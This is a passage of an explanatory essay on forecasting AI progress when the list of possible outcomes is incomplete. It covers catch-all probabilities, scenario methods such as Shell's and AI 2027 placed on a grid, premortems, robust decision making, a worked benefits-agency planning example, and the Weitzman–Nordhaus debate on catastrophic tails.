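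Under the logarithmic score, forecasters do best by giving the catch-all category a probability equal to the average rate of unlisted outcomes they expect. Someone who thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20% should choose 11%, the average of the two. Forecasters who are unsure how incomplete their list is should therefore leave more probability for unlisted outcomes than their lower estimate alone would suggest.

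### The objection that a catch-all is an empty hedge

Adding "something else" to a prediction makes it impossible to be wrong, unless the forecaster gives "something else" a probability. Doing so reduces the probability left for the named outcomes, so the forecaster receives a larger penalty whenever one of them happens. Somebody who put 90% on "something else" would add 3.3 points to their penalty each time, or 66 points over 20 questions without a surprise. Over many questions, their record would also show whether the probabilities they gave "something else" were too high or too low.

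The critics are also right that a catch-all contains little information. A forecaster who gives it 10% gets some credit when an unlisted outcome happens, but shouldn't claim to have predicted that outcome. The catch-all is useful because it leaves only 90% for the listed outcomes. A company that has prepared for shortages of chips, electricity and money may believe it is ready for any slowdown in AI progress. With a 10% catch-all, it knows it has a one-in-ten chance of facing a slowdown with some other main cause.

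Forecasters can also divide the catch-all by effect instead of cause, so that evidence can count for or against each part. In a forecast of time horizons, a 10% catch-all might consist of 4% for an unlisted cause that makes growth slower than any of the listed curves, 4% for one that makes it faster, and 2% for a change that makes time horizons useless as a measure. The forecaster doesn't have to know what the causes are. If the measured horizon in 2028 were far below every listed curve, the forecaster could raise the first 4% and lower the second, which wouldn't be possible with a single entry for "something else".

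## Using scenarios to find what the list is missing

A catch-all reserves probability for unlisted outcomes, but nobody can prepare in detail for "something else". Scenario work is meant to move outcomes from the catch-all to the list. A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for people to notice what they had overlooked.

### Shell's method

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn began writing scenarios at the research organisation RAND in the 1950s. Pierre Wack adapted the method for business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, and described his work in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985. His team's first scenarios combined high and low values of the obvious uncertainties, and managers learned little from them. Wack then began to separate what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. He compared this to hearing of heavy rain on the upper Ganges and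 forecasting that floods will follow downstream a few days later.

The conditions for a rise in oil prices were already in place. Demand was growing fast, and some of the biggest exporters earned more than they could spend, so they had little reason to keep increasing production. Wack argued that oil would stay cheap only if three miracles happened at once: huge new discoveries, exporters willing to run down their reserves for money they didn't need, and no war or accident while the industry had almost no spare capacity. Managers had treated cheap oil as the normal case, but his analysis made it look like the least plausible one. The team presented its scenarios in 1972, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974.

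Wack's team didn't predict the war that set off the price rise, and he later judged that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres had really acted on the scenarios. One famous success also can't show how often the method works.

Peter Schwartz, who succeeded Wack at Shell, set out the procedure in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). In condensed form, it has six steps:

1. Choose the decision that the scenarios should inform.
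2. List the forces that could affect it.
3. Separate the near-certain forces from the uncertain ones, and rank the uncertain ones by importance.
4. Build a few scenarios from different values of the most important uncertainties.
5. Work out how the decision would turn out in each scenario.
6. Choose early signs that would show which scenario is happening.

Some parts of AI's future are nearly certain too. For example, the data centres already under construction largely determine how much computing power companies will have in 2028, but how they will use it is uncertain.

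### What the published scenarios assume

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 while racing a Chinese rival. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the Americans slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They assume that advances in AI speed up further AI research and that a few people in companies and governments make the decisions that matter. In a footnote, they dismiss Congress and the courts as too slow and too divided to stop OpenBrain.

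*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the main rival account. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method can be quick, but people then have to build products with it and reorganise their work around those products, and they have good reason to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, cites research that supports the comparison. American factories' productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after they began to adopt it. The essay's account fits hospitals and banks much better than AI companies, which can adopt their own systems at once.

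Narayanan and Kapoor also made the checkable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Sarma and colleagues report an extrapolation in which language models match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A clear and lasting lead for AI would refute the prediction, but a tie would not.

Official scenarios are shorter and cover more possibilities. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026) has four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They differ in what AI can do, but leave open who controls it and how governments react. The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 that also differ in who owns the systems and how people use them.

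Unlike the same group's earlier *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes what the group thinks should happen, rather than what it expects. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

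### A grid for AI in 2032

People who write scenarios one at a time tend to write the ones they already find interesting. In morphological analysis, the analyst chooses several variables, lists a few values for each, and examines every combination, including the less interesting ones. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s and used it to search for new kinds of jet engine.

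With n variables of v values each, there are vⁿ combinations. The analyst can remove impossible ones by checking the v² · n(n − 1)/2 pairs of values, because one impossible pair eliminates every combination that contains it. Six variables with three values each give 729 combinations but only 135 pairs.

The grid below uses three variables, which closely match a set that Sarma and colleagues mention for classifying AI futures:

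- Pace is the average doubling time of METR's time horizon from now until 2032: under three months (fast), three to six months (steady) or over six months (slow).
- The strongest systems belong to one project, to a few companies or to many developers.
- Institutions rely mostly on voluntary rules, pass binding national rules or agree on international limits to AI development that inspectors can verify.

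Progress can't be fast under verified limits on development, which rules out three of the 27 combinations. The placements are approximate because few of the scenarios specify all three variables. The OECD's scenarios are not included because they differ only in the pace of progress.

| Pace and holder | Voluntary rules | National rules | International limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one project | *AI 2027*, race ending; UK, "Advanced AI on a knife edge" | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | impossible |
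| Fast, a few companies | empty | empty | impossible |
| Fast, many developers | UK, "Unpredictable advanced AI" | empty | impossible |
| Steady, one project | empty | empty | empty |
| Steady, a few companies | UK, "AI disrupts the workforce" | empty | empty |
| Steady, many developers | UK, "AI Wild West" | *AI as Normal Technology* | empty |
| Slow, one project | empty | empty | empty |
| Slow, a few companies | UK, "AI disappoints" | empty | empty |
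| Slow, many developers | empty | empty | *AI 2040* |

Sixteen of the 24 possible cells are empty. At the end of 2026, progress is steady by this definition and a few companies hold the strongest systems. If AI speeds up its own development much further, progress will become fast while a few companies still hold the strongest systems, and none of these scenarios falls in that row.

The difference between that row and *AI 2027* matters because a company with a nine-month lead can stop for three months to test a dangerous model and still be first, but a company with a one-month lead can't. So one outcome to add to the list is that two or three companies automate their research within weeks of one another and none is willing to pause alone.

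Other empty cells are useful because they look odd, such as the one where a single project holds the strongest systems without unusually fast progress. A financial crash could produce that outcome, because if investors stopped paying for data centres, the last solvent company could buy its rivals' chips cheaply. A forecaster who had listed "falling investment" only as a cause of slower progress might never have thought of it as a route to monopoly.

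In the cell that combines slow progress, many developers and voluntary rules, the best models largely stop improving and cheap copies catch up. Security teams would then lose the head start they get from using new models before criminals can. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a long stagnation would change the whole strategic situation, but they don't develop that scenario.

*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) calls for a large set of competing scenarios and argues that a plan is more likely to contain unnoticed contradictions if nobody has worked through it concretely. The empty cells are a reasonable place to start, though many will turn out to be too unlikely to justify a long scenario.

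A grid can only combine variables that somebody has already chosen. In early 2026, few people would have included whether the internet's cryptography would hold, and without that variable, no combination would have covered December's discovery.

### Premortems and early signs

A premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, can supply the missing variables. The leader of a group announces that its plan has failed completely. Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down why, and then the members take turns reading out one reason at a time. The exercise makes finding weaknesses part of everyone's job, including members who would normally keep quiet about them.

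A group of AI forecasters could imagine that it is December 2032 and their forecast was wrong. Half would explain why AI had gone far beyond the forecast, and the other half why it had fallen far short. Someone in the second half might write that insurers refused to cover work done by AI agents. If insurance isn't among the forecast's variables, the group can add it to the list.

In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain. Klein cited the experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it, but the researchers didn't test whether the reasons were correct. Thinking of more reasons helps fill in an incomplete list, but it isn't evidence that failure is likely.

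Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for published forecasts. They find that single teams build most of the influential models and hardly any outsiders test them. They want independent red teams to write scenarios in which a leading forecast fails, and they want economists, historians and others to join a field that computer scientists dominate. They say their review isn't a systematic survey of the literature, and language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked.

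The last step in Schwartz's procedure is to look for early signs. In 1975 the management scholar Igor Ansoff urged companies to prepare a little in response to "weak signals", hints too vague to justify a full response, and to do more as the evidence grew. Most such hints are false alarms, so forecasters should decide in advance how much each one would change their estimate. Suppose a scenario has a 5% chance, and a sign would appear 60% of the time if the scenario were under way and 20% of the time otherwise. Seeing the sign triples the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, which raises the chance to about 14%, so the scenario deserves more attention but is still unlikely.

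Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or once it automates more than half of AI research. They advise against tying automatic policies to such thresholds, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and people disagreed about what each one meant.

### *AI 2027* against events

A scenario with dates and numbers also lets people see which of their assumptions failed. The parts of *AI 2027* differed widely in how close they came to the predicted pace, which the averages reported earlier (65% and later 75% of that pace) don't show.

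| Prediction in *AI 2027* or the model behind it | What had happened by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 | On course for about 15 hours | About 11 months late |
| Leading company earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion together in July, so one had at least $50 billion | Early |
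| AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 1.9 times by the end | Kwa's estimate for the spring was 1.7 times; METR's for the autumn implies more than 1.9 | On time or early |
| Leading company withholds its best model in January 2027 | Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Nine months early |
| Leading company is three to nine months ahead | Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied in November | Wrong |
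| China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | Chinese companies were still launching rival models in the autumn | Has not happened |
| Stock market rises 30% in 2026 | AI shares fell sharply in the autumn | Wrong |

The 15-hour figure comes from extending the spring and September measurements at METR's November pace. It is an eighth of the predicted 120 hours, or three doublings short. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found the 80% horizon growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model. The model's curve then steepened, while the real one kept roughly its old pace. A forecast whose curve steepens over time can look accurate for a year before it goes badly wrong.

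The research speed-up is the least certain entry. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it to be behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. If METR is right, AI's contribution is now five months ahead of the scenario, but if Kwa's lower estimate is closer, it is on schedule.

Lifland and Kokotajlo update a detailed scenario by measuring how fast events have followed it, then speeding up or slowing down the rest. The scenario puts the transition from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. In February, they moved that transition to somewhere between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November, the group again expected automated AI researchers in 2027.

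A single multiplier works only if all of a scenario's predictions run early or late together. In *AI 2027*, AI masters long coding projects and then transforms research. In 2026, the research speed-up seems to have arrived on time or early, while reliable work on long tasks ran almost a year late. This suggests an outcome the scenario leaves out, in which AI greatly speeds up research but people still need to check most long tasks.

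The scenario's 2026 chapters also contain nothing like the year's mathematical results or the weaknesses in cryptography. The scenario did predict that AI would be good at hacking, but it had AI attacking software rather than the mathematics beneath it.

An earlier scenario, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* from August 2021, did better at finding what a list would miss. He and his co-authors say it got many things wrong but predicted the rise of step-by-step reasoning, the use of more computing power per question, and American controls on chip exports. The tally of ten surprises from 2020 to 2026 counted step-by-step reasoning as never described. If their reading of the old post is fair, only one of the ten had never been described. A scenario writer has to say what happens next month, and so must fill gaps that a list-maker can skip. However, this is only one success, and Kokotajlo himself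 helped to assess it.

### Why good stories seem too likely

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even though it makes the scenario less probable. At a conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension, because it includes the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for suspending relations that the forecasters hadn't thought of.

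The same effect makes it easy to overrate a long scenario. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 12% chance. Sarma and colleagues report that a standard complaint about *AI 2027* is that plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. The complaint is fair against readers who expect the story to come true, but Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as one of many possible futures. Many readers evidently took the title as a forecast, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were later.

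Writing several scenarios doesn't solve the problem. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts to imagine different futures for Canada and Japan in detail. The probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Experts who drew on many ideas were usually the better forecasters, but they inflated their probabilities more than those who relied on one big idea, apparently because they found it easier to imagine how each future might come about. Support theory describes the same effect, but with single causes rather than whole stories.

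However, the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that people who worked through scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, unless the scenarios were too extreme to believe. This is an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. Scenarios can therefore help people judge how wide a forecast should be, even if they also mislead them about which outcome is likely.

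### Assigning the probabilities separately

Rescaling the inflated probabilities to add up to 100% isn't enough. Suppose that after a workshop a group gives four scenarios probabilities of 50%, 40%, 35% and 25%, which total 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 33%, 27%, 23% and 17%, which still favours the most vivid story and leaves nothing for the catch-all.

It is better to use the stories to extend the list, put them away, and rewrite each new outcome as one plain sentence. Someone who didn't write the stories can then assign the probabilities from trends and past cases. With a grid, that person can estimate one variable at a time. The figures here are only an illustration:

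| Question | Fast progress, a few companies, voluntary rules | Steady progress, one project, voluntary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this pace | 25% | 45% |
| Chance of this holder, given the pace | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of these rules, given both | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of the cell | 9% | 1.1% |

If the chances at each step add up to 100%, the chances in the cells do too. The second column includes the financial crash that only one company survives, so that outcome has at most a 1.1% chance on these figures, however convincing the story. Most outcomes that scenario work adds to a list will be about as unlikely, but once they are listed, a company can check with little effort whether it would survive them.

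The three variables' values are meant to cover every case, so the grid has no cell for "something else", but it can still be missing a variable. The forecaster should therefore separately estimate the chance that, in 2032, the factor that matters most to the decision will be one that none of the three variables measures, as the cryptographic weaknesses would have been.

Forecasters can also write down their probabilities before the scenario work begins and compare them with their later estimates. If their estimate for a financial crash has risen from 5% to 15% and nobody can name a new fact or argument that justifies the change, it probably rose just because they had worked through the story, and they should go back to 5%.

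## Choosing actions that hold up when the list is incomplete

A forecaster who leaves 10% of the probability for "something else" can't say what to prepare for, but can still help people choose between plans. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the contingencies in defence planning. Planners work out how they would respond to a conflict over Taiwan even if they disagree about how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues add that two people can accept the same forecast and rightly act differently because their aims, budgets or tolerance for risk differ.

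Planners face deep uncertainty when they don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely each outcome is or how much it matters. A plan that is best for the most likely future may fail badly in another. Many planners therefore look for a robust action, one that does acceptably well in many futures even if it is best in none.

### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed a method for finding such actions. An analyst proposes a plan, simulates it in hundreds or thousands of futures, searches for the conditions in which it fails, and amends it. The analyst measures failure by regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result any available plan would have achieved in the same future:

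regret(plan, future) = best result in that future − this plan's result

Their example was economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. One early plan, No Increase, allowed no rise in pollution per unit of output after 2010. It did well in most of the futures they first examined. They then used a computer to search for its worst case, and found a future in which nature could absorb far more pollution than expected but clean growth was extremely expensive in poor countries. There, the plan badly damaged those countries' economies to prevent pollution damage that would not have happened. It scored −7 on a measure of welfare and environmental quality, while another plan would have scored 6, so No Increase had a regret of 13.

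The amended plan, Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it whenever the yearly cost passed 1% of output. It had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. Lempert and colleagues calculated that another plan would become the better choice only if each of those 51 futures were nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, for a combined probability of about 19%. People who could never agree on a probability for every future may be able to agree on whether the combined probability of those 51 is above or below 19%.

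The simulation can't include a future that its designers left out, so Lempert and colleagues asked others at RAND to think of surprises that might defeat the plan. The group suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic, and later generations who live in virtual worlds and don't care about nature. Safety Valve held up against all three, though the technological leap cut the required odds from ten times to five times. Lempert and colleagues concede that, with more time, the group would probably have found a surprise that defeated it.

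### Plans that name their own triggers

Safety Valve did better than No Increase because it could change course. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a planning method built around such changes. For each action, planners estimate a "sell-by date", the time after which it will no longer meet their goals. They then map which actions could follow it. The plan also names what to monitor (signposts) and the values at which the next action starts (triggers).

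They tried the method on Dutch water management. The lake that stores much of the country's fresh water could meet demand for about 30 years under existing policy, and for about 10 more with modest improvements. After that, the government could let the lake rise with the sea and raise the dikes, or keep the lake low with huge pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store extra water, so planners should notice this conflict decades before they have to choose.

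An estimate of when a dike will no longer be adequate only needs to be accurate to within a decade or so. People planning for AI have much less room for error, because a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold between annual reviews. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn that annual reviews will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

A trigger set too low causes false alarms until people stop taking it seriously, while one set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that leading AI companies already have triggers for stricter safeguards, but that these mostly govern each company's own models. He proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file their "if-then" plans before a crisis. Officials can also promise to adapt merely to put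 off a hard choice, as Lempert and colleagues note, but a named threshold with a date makes that harder.

### A worked example

Suppose that in 2027 a public agency must choose how to handle benefit claims in 2032. It has three plans:

- Recruit: hire and train more case workers.
- Automate: sign a ten-year contract for AI agents to decide nearly all claims, and let most case workers go.
- Split: give half the claims to AI and the rest to staff.

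All the probabilities and payoffs below are invented. Payoffs are in millions of pounds a year, compared with present arrangements. Nobody can know the payoffs in a future that nobody has described, so the agency assumes a shock that leaves AI systems unusable for months, without specifying its cause.

| Plan | Levels off (20%) | Stays exponential (45%) | Accelerates (25%) | Not on the list (10%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
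|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit | 50 | 10 | −20 | 0 | 9.5 | 130 |
| Automate | −40 | 80 | 110 | −100 | 45.5 | 100 |
| Split | 20 | 50 | 50 | −40 | 35 | 60 |

The expected value of Automate is 0.2 × (−40) + 0.45 × 80 + 0.25 × 110 + 0.1 × (−100), which equals 45.5. Its largest regret is 100, in the unlisted future, where Recruit would have given 0 instead of −100. An agency that wants the highest expected value should choose Automate, and one that wants to limit its largest regret should choose Split.

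This table treats each plan as fixed until 2032, but the agency could review its choice in 2029. If it had recruited, it could still start to automate, though late, whereas if it had automated, it could leave the contract but couldn't quickly replace the staff it had lost. Split is the easiest plan to change in either direction, provided the agency pays £5 million a year for a contract it can leave or expand. For another £8 million a year, it could keep a reserve of trained staff and a way of processing claims without AI, which would improve the result in the unlisted future by £50 million.

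| Plan with a review in 2029 | Levels off | Stays exponential | Accelerates | Not on the list | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit | 50 | 35 | 20 | 0 | 30.8 | 90 |
| Automate | −25 | 80 | 110 | −90 | 49.5 | 97 |
| Split, flexible contract | 35 | 65 | 85 | −35 | 54 | 42 |
| Split, flexible contract and reserve | 27 | 57 | 77 | 7 | 51 | 33 |

Split with a flexible contract now has the highest expected value, and its largest regret is less than half that of Automate. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends designing AI policies from the start so that they can be revised and reversed. The example supports this, because the ability to change course adds £19 million a year to the value of Split, though only £4 million to that of Automate.

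The catch-all also affects the choice. If the agency had given it no probability and scaled up the other three, Automate would have come out ahead, 65 to 64. With the catch-all at 10%, Automate is the better choice only if the agency puts the chance of acceleration above about 39%.

Spare capacity is harder to justify. The reserve costs £8 million in every future and saves £50 million only in the unlisted one, so it pays for itself on average only if that future has a probability of at least 16%. At 10%, the reserve lowers the expected value by £3 million a year but cuts the largest regret by £9 million. An agency whose claimants would go hungry if payments stopped might well accept that cost.

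Minimizing the largest regret is a poor rule to follow alone. It ignores how likely each future is, so adding a bad enough future to the table, however far-fetched, could change the choice. The rule works better as a check on the plan with the highest expected value.

### Signs that should change the forecast

The agency also needs to know which of the first three futures is happening. The thresholds below are suggestions based on late-2026 trends. For the time horizon, the middle column assumes that it keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026. The limits on either side are half and twice the projected figure, to allow for measurement error.

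| Observation | Date | Towards levelling off | Consistent with exponential growth | Towards acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' unaided success on research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | October 2027 | Under 50% | About 60% | Over 80% |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | November 2027 | Under 181 | 188 to 193 | Over 202 |
| Best 50% time horizon on METR's tasks | December 2027 | Under 360 hours | About 720 hours | Over 1,440 hours |
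| Growth in leading companies' power capacity during 2030, judged from building sites | December 2028 | Under 1.5 times | 2 to 3 times | No threshold |

A low reading in the last row would suggest a longer doubling time, not an end to growth. The row has no threshold for acceleration because growth could accelerate through software alone.

A single reading should shift the probabilities but not be treated as conclusive. In the example, the odds of levelling off against exponential growth start at 20 to 45, or 4 to 9. If a time horizon under 360 hours is four times as likely when progress is levelling off as under exponential growth, the odds become 16 to 9. A second low reading on a different measure would be a good reason to act. If the measures clearly contradict one another, with the index rising sharply while success on real work falls, perhaps none of the three futures is happening and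 the catch-all should be given a higher probability.

By 2029 the time horizon will probably be too long to measure, so the agency should also run its own test. It could set aside 1,000 old claims that experts have decided and give them to the newest AI systems every three months. The latest useful date for a trigger depends on how long the agency needs to respond. If case workers need 18 months of training, a trigger that comes after the middle of 2030 is too late to train them by January 2032.

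### Weitzman and Nordhaus on catastrophic tails

The example assumed that the unlisted future would do modest harm, but it might be a catastrophe. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that even a very improbable catastrophe can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. People learn a lot from experience about ordinary outcomes but very little about extreme ones, which are rare. Anyone who allows for this ignorance ends up with a "fat tail", in which probabilities fall only slowly as outcomes get worse. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that, under his assumptions, the expected benefit of protecting against disaster is then infinite unless the analyst limits how bad a disaster can be.

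His fellow economist William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a simpler version to explain why. Let c be the amount people have left to consume after a disaster. As c approaches zero, its probability density is proportional to c^k, and the harm is proportional to 1/c^(α − 1), where α measures how strongly people dislike risk. Each time c halves, two things happen:

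- the probability of ending up in that range shrinks by a factor of 2^(k + 1)
- the harm grows by a factor of 2^(α − 1)

If k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, the probability shrinks 5.7-fold at each step while the harm grows 2.8-fold. Each step adds half as much expected harm as the one before, so the total is finite. If k is 1 and α is 3.5, the probability shrinks fourfold and the harm grows 5.7-fold, so each step adds more than the last and the total is infinite. In general, the total is infinite only if α is at least k + 2, so a fat tail alone isn't enough to make it infinite.

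Nordhaus also thinks it is unrealistic to assume an infinite loss, because that implies people would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit the Earth. He examined falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that severe falls were common. But the tail of the distribution wasn't fat enough to produce the theorem's result unless people disliked risk more than they usually seem to.

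Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. His data are less reassuring, because a country that collapses can still get trade and help from the rest of the world, which wouldn't be possible if disaster struck everywhere. The Intercept reports that the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Nicholas Stern and Charlotte Taylor later called models like his "inadequate to capture deep uncertainty and extreme risk". The two men also partly agree, since Weitzman accepts that analysts need some finite value for the survival of civilisation, and Nordhaus accepts that rare disasters sometimes dominate a decision. Both mention AI in passing as another possible source of catastrophe, Weitzman as "runaway computer systems" and Nordhaus as "robotic enslavement".

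Nordhaus suggests a test, which he illustrates with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners work out how far from the fault to allow building if they consider only earthquakes likely to happen once a century, then repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer ones. If the distance stops changing much, they can stop. If it keeps growing, the answer depends on the rarest earthquakes. The benefits agency could do the same. A disaster with a one in 1,000 chance would justify the reserve if the reserve would then save £3 billion a year, because that saving is worth £3 million a year on average. If the agency can't rule out losses that large, its choice depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

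### Acting on dangers nobody has named

The general objection to such reasoning is that unnamed dangers can justify anything. People who want to halt AI development can appeal to unknown disasters that AI might cause, and people who want to speed it up can appeal to unknown disasters that only better AI could prevent. If neither side can say more, the arguments cancel out. Weitzman himself wondered whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and noted that remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, have fat tails of their own.

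One way to compare dangers is by how much people know about each. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, which is some reason to doubt that modified crops will overrun wild plants. But nobody has seen the climate respond to so much greenhouse gas so quickly. By this test, AI that improves itself deserves more caution than a new crop, because it has no comparable record. However, the test doesn't show which policy would be safer.

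Another reply is that general resilience is useful whatever the danger turns out to be. An agency that can pay claims without AI is better prepared for a cyberattack, a bankrupt supplier, a court ruling against automated decisions, and some events that nobody has imagined. Similarly, encryption built to resist quantum computers was also unaffected by the weaknesses that AI found in December 2026. People who disagree about whether to slow AI down can still support resilience.

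This is a good defence of modest precautions, but it doesn't justify unlimited spending. The reserve of case workers was worth its cost on average only if the probability of needing it was high enough, and it would be useless in a disaster that killed the staff too. Mengesha accepts that prevention matters more than recovery for risks to human survival. He also explains that companies and governments buy too little resilience because the buyer bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to others. A sensible rule is to take a precaution against unnamed dangers if it would also help against several named ones and its downside has a known limit. A permanent ban on AI in public services would fail this rule because nobody can say how much good it would prevent.

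Planners should prepare for unlisted benefits as carefully as for unlisted dangers. The No Increase plan did the most damage in a future far better than its designers feared. Haasnoot and colleagues include actions for good news, such as "seizing" actions, which planners take at once to exploit a likely opportunity, and "capitalizing" actions, which they hold ready for a trigger. The benefits agency might reserve the right to add new services to its AI contract and give a few staff time to try them.

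Good surprises also change the value of the reserve. Suppose half of the catch-all's 10% covers surprises that help the agency. If the reserve staff were useful only in a crisis, the catch-all would have to reach 32% before they paid for themselves, twice the earlier figure. If they could also test a promising new system and gain £30 million a year from it, the break-even point would fall to 20%. Even then, at 10%, the reserve would lower the expected value by £4 million a year, and the agency would have to decide whether protection against its worst outcome was worth that much.
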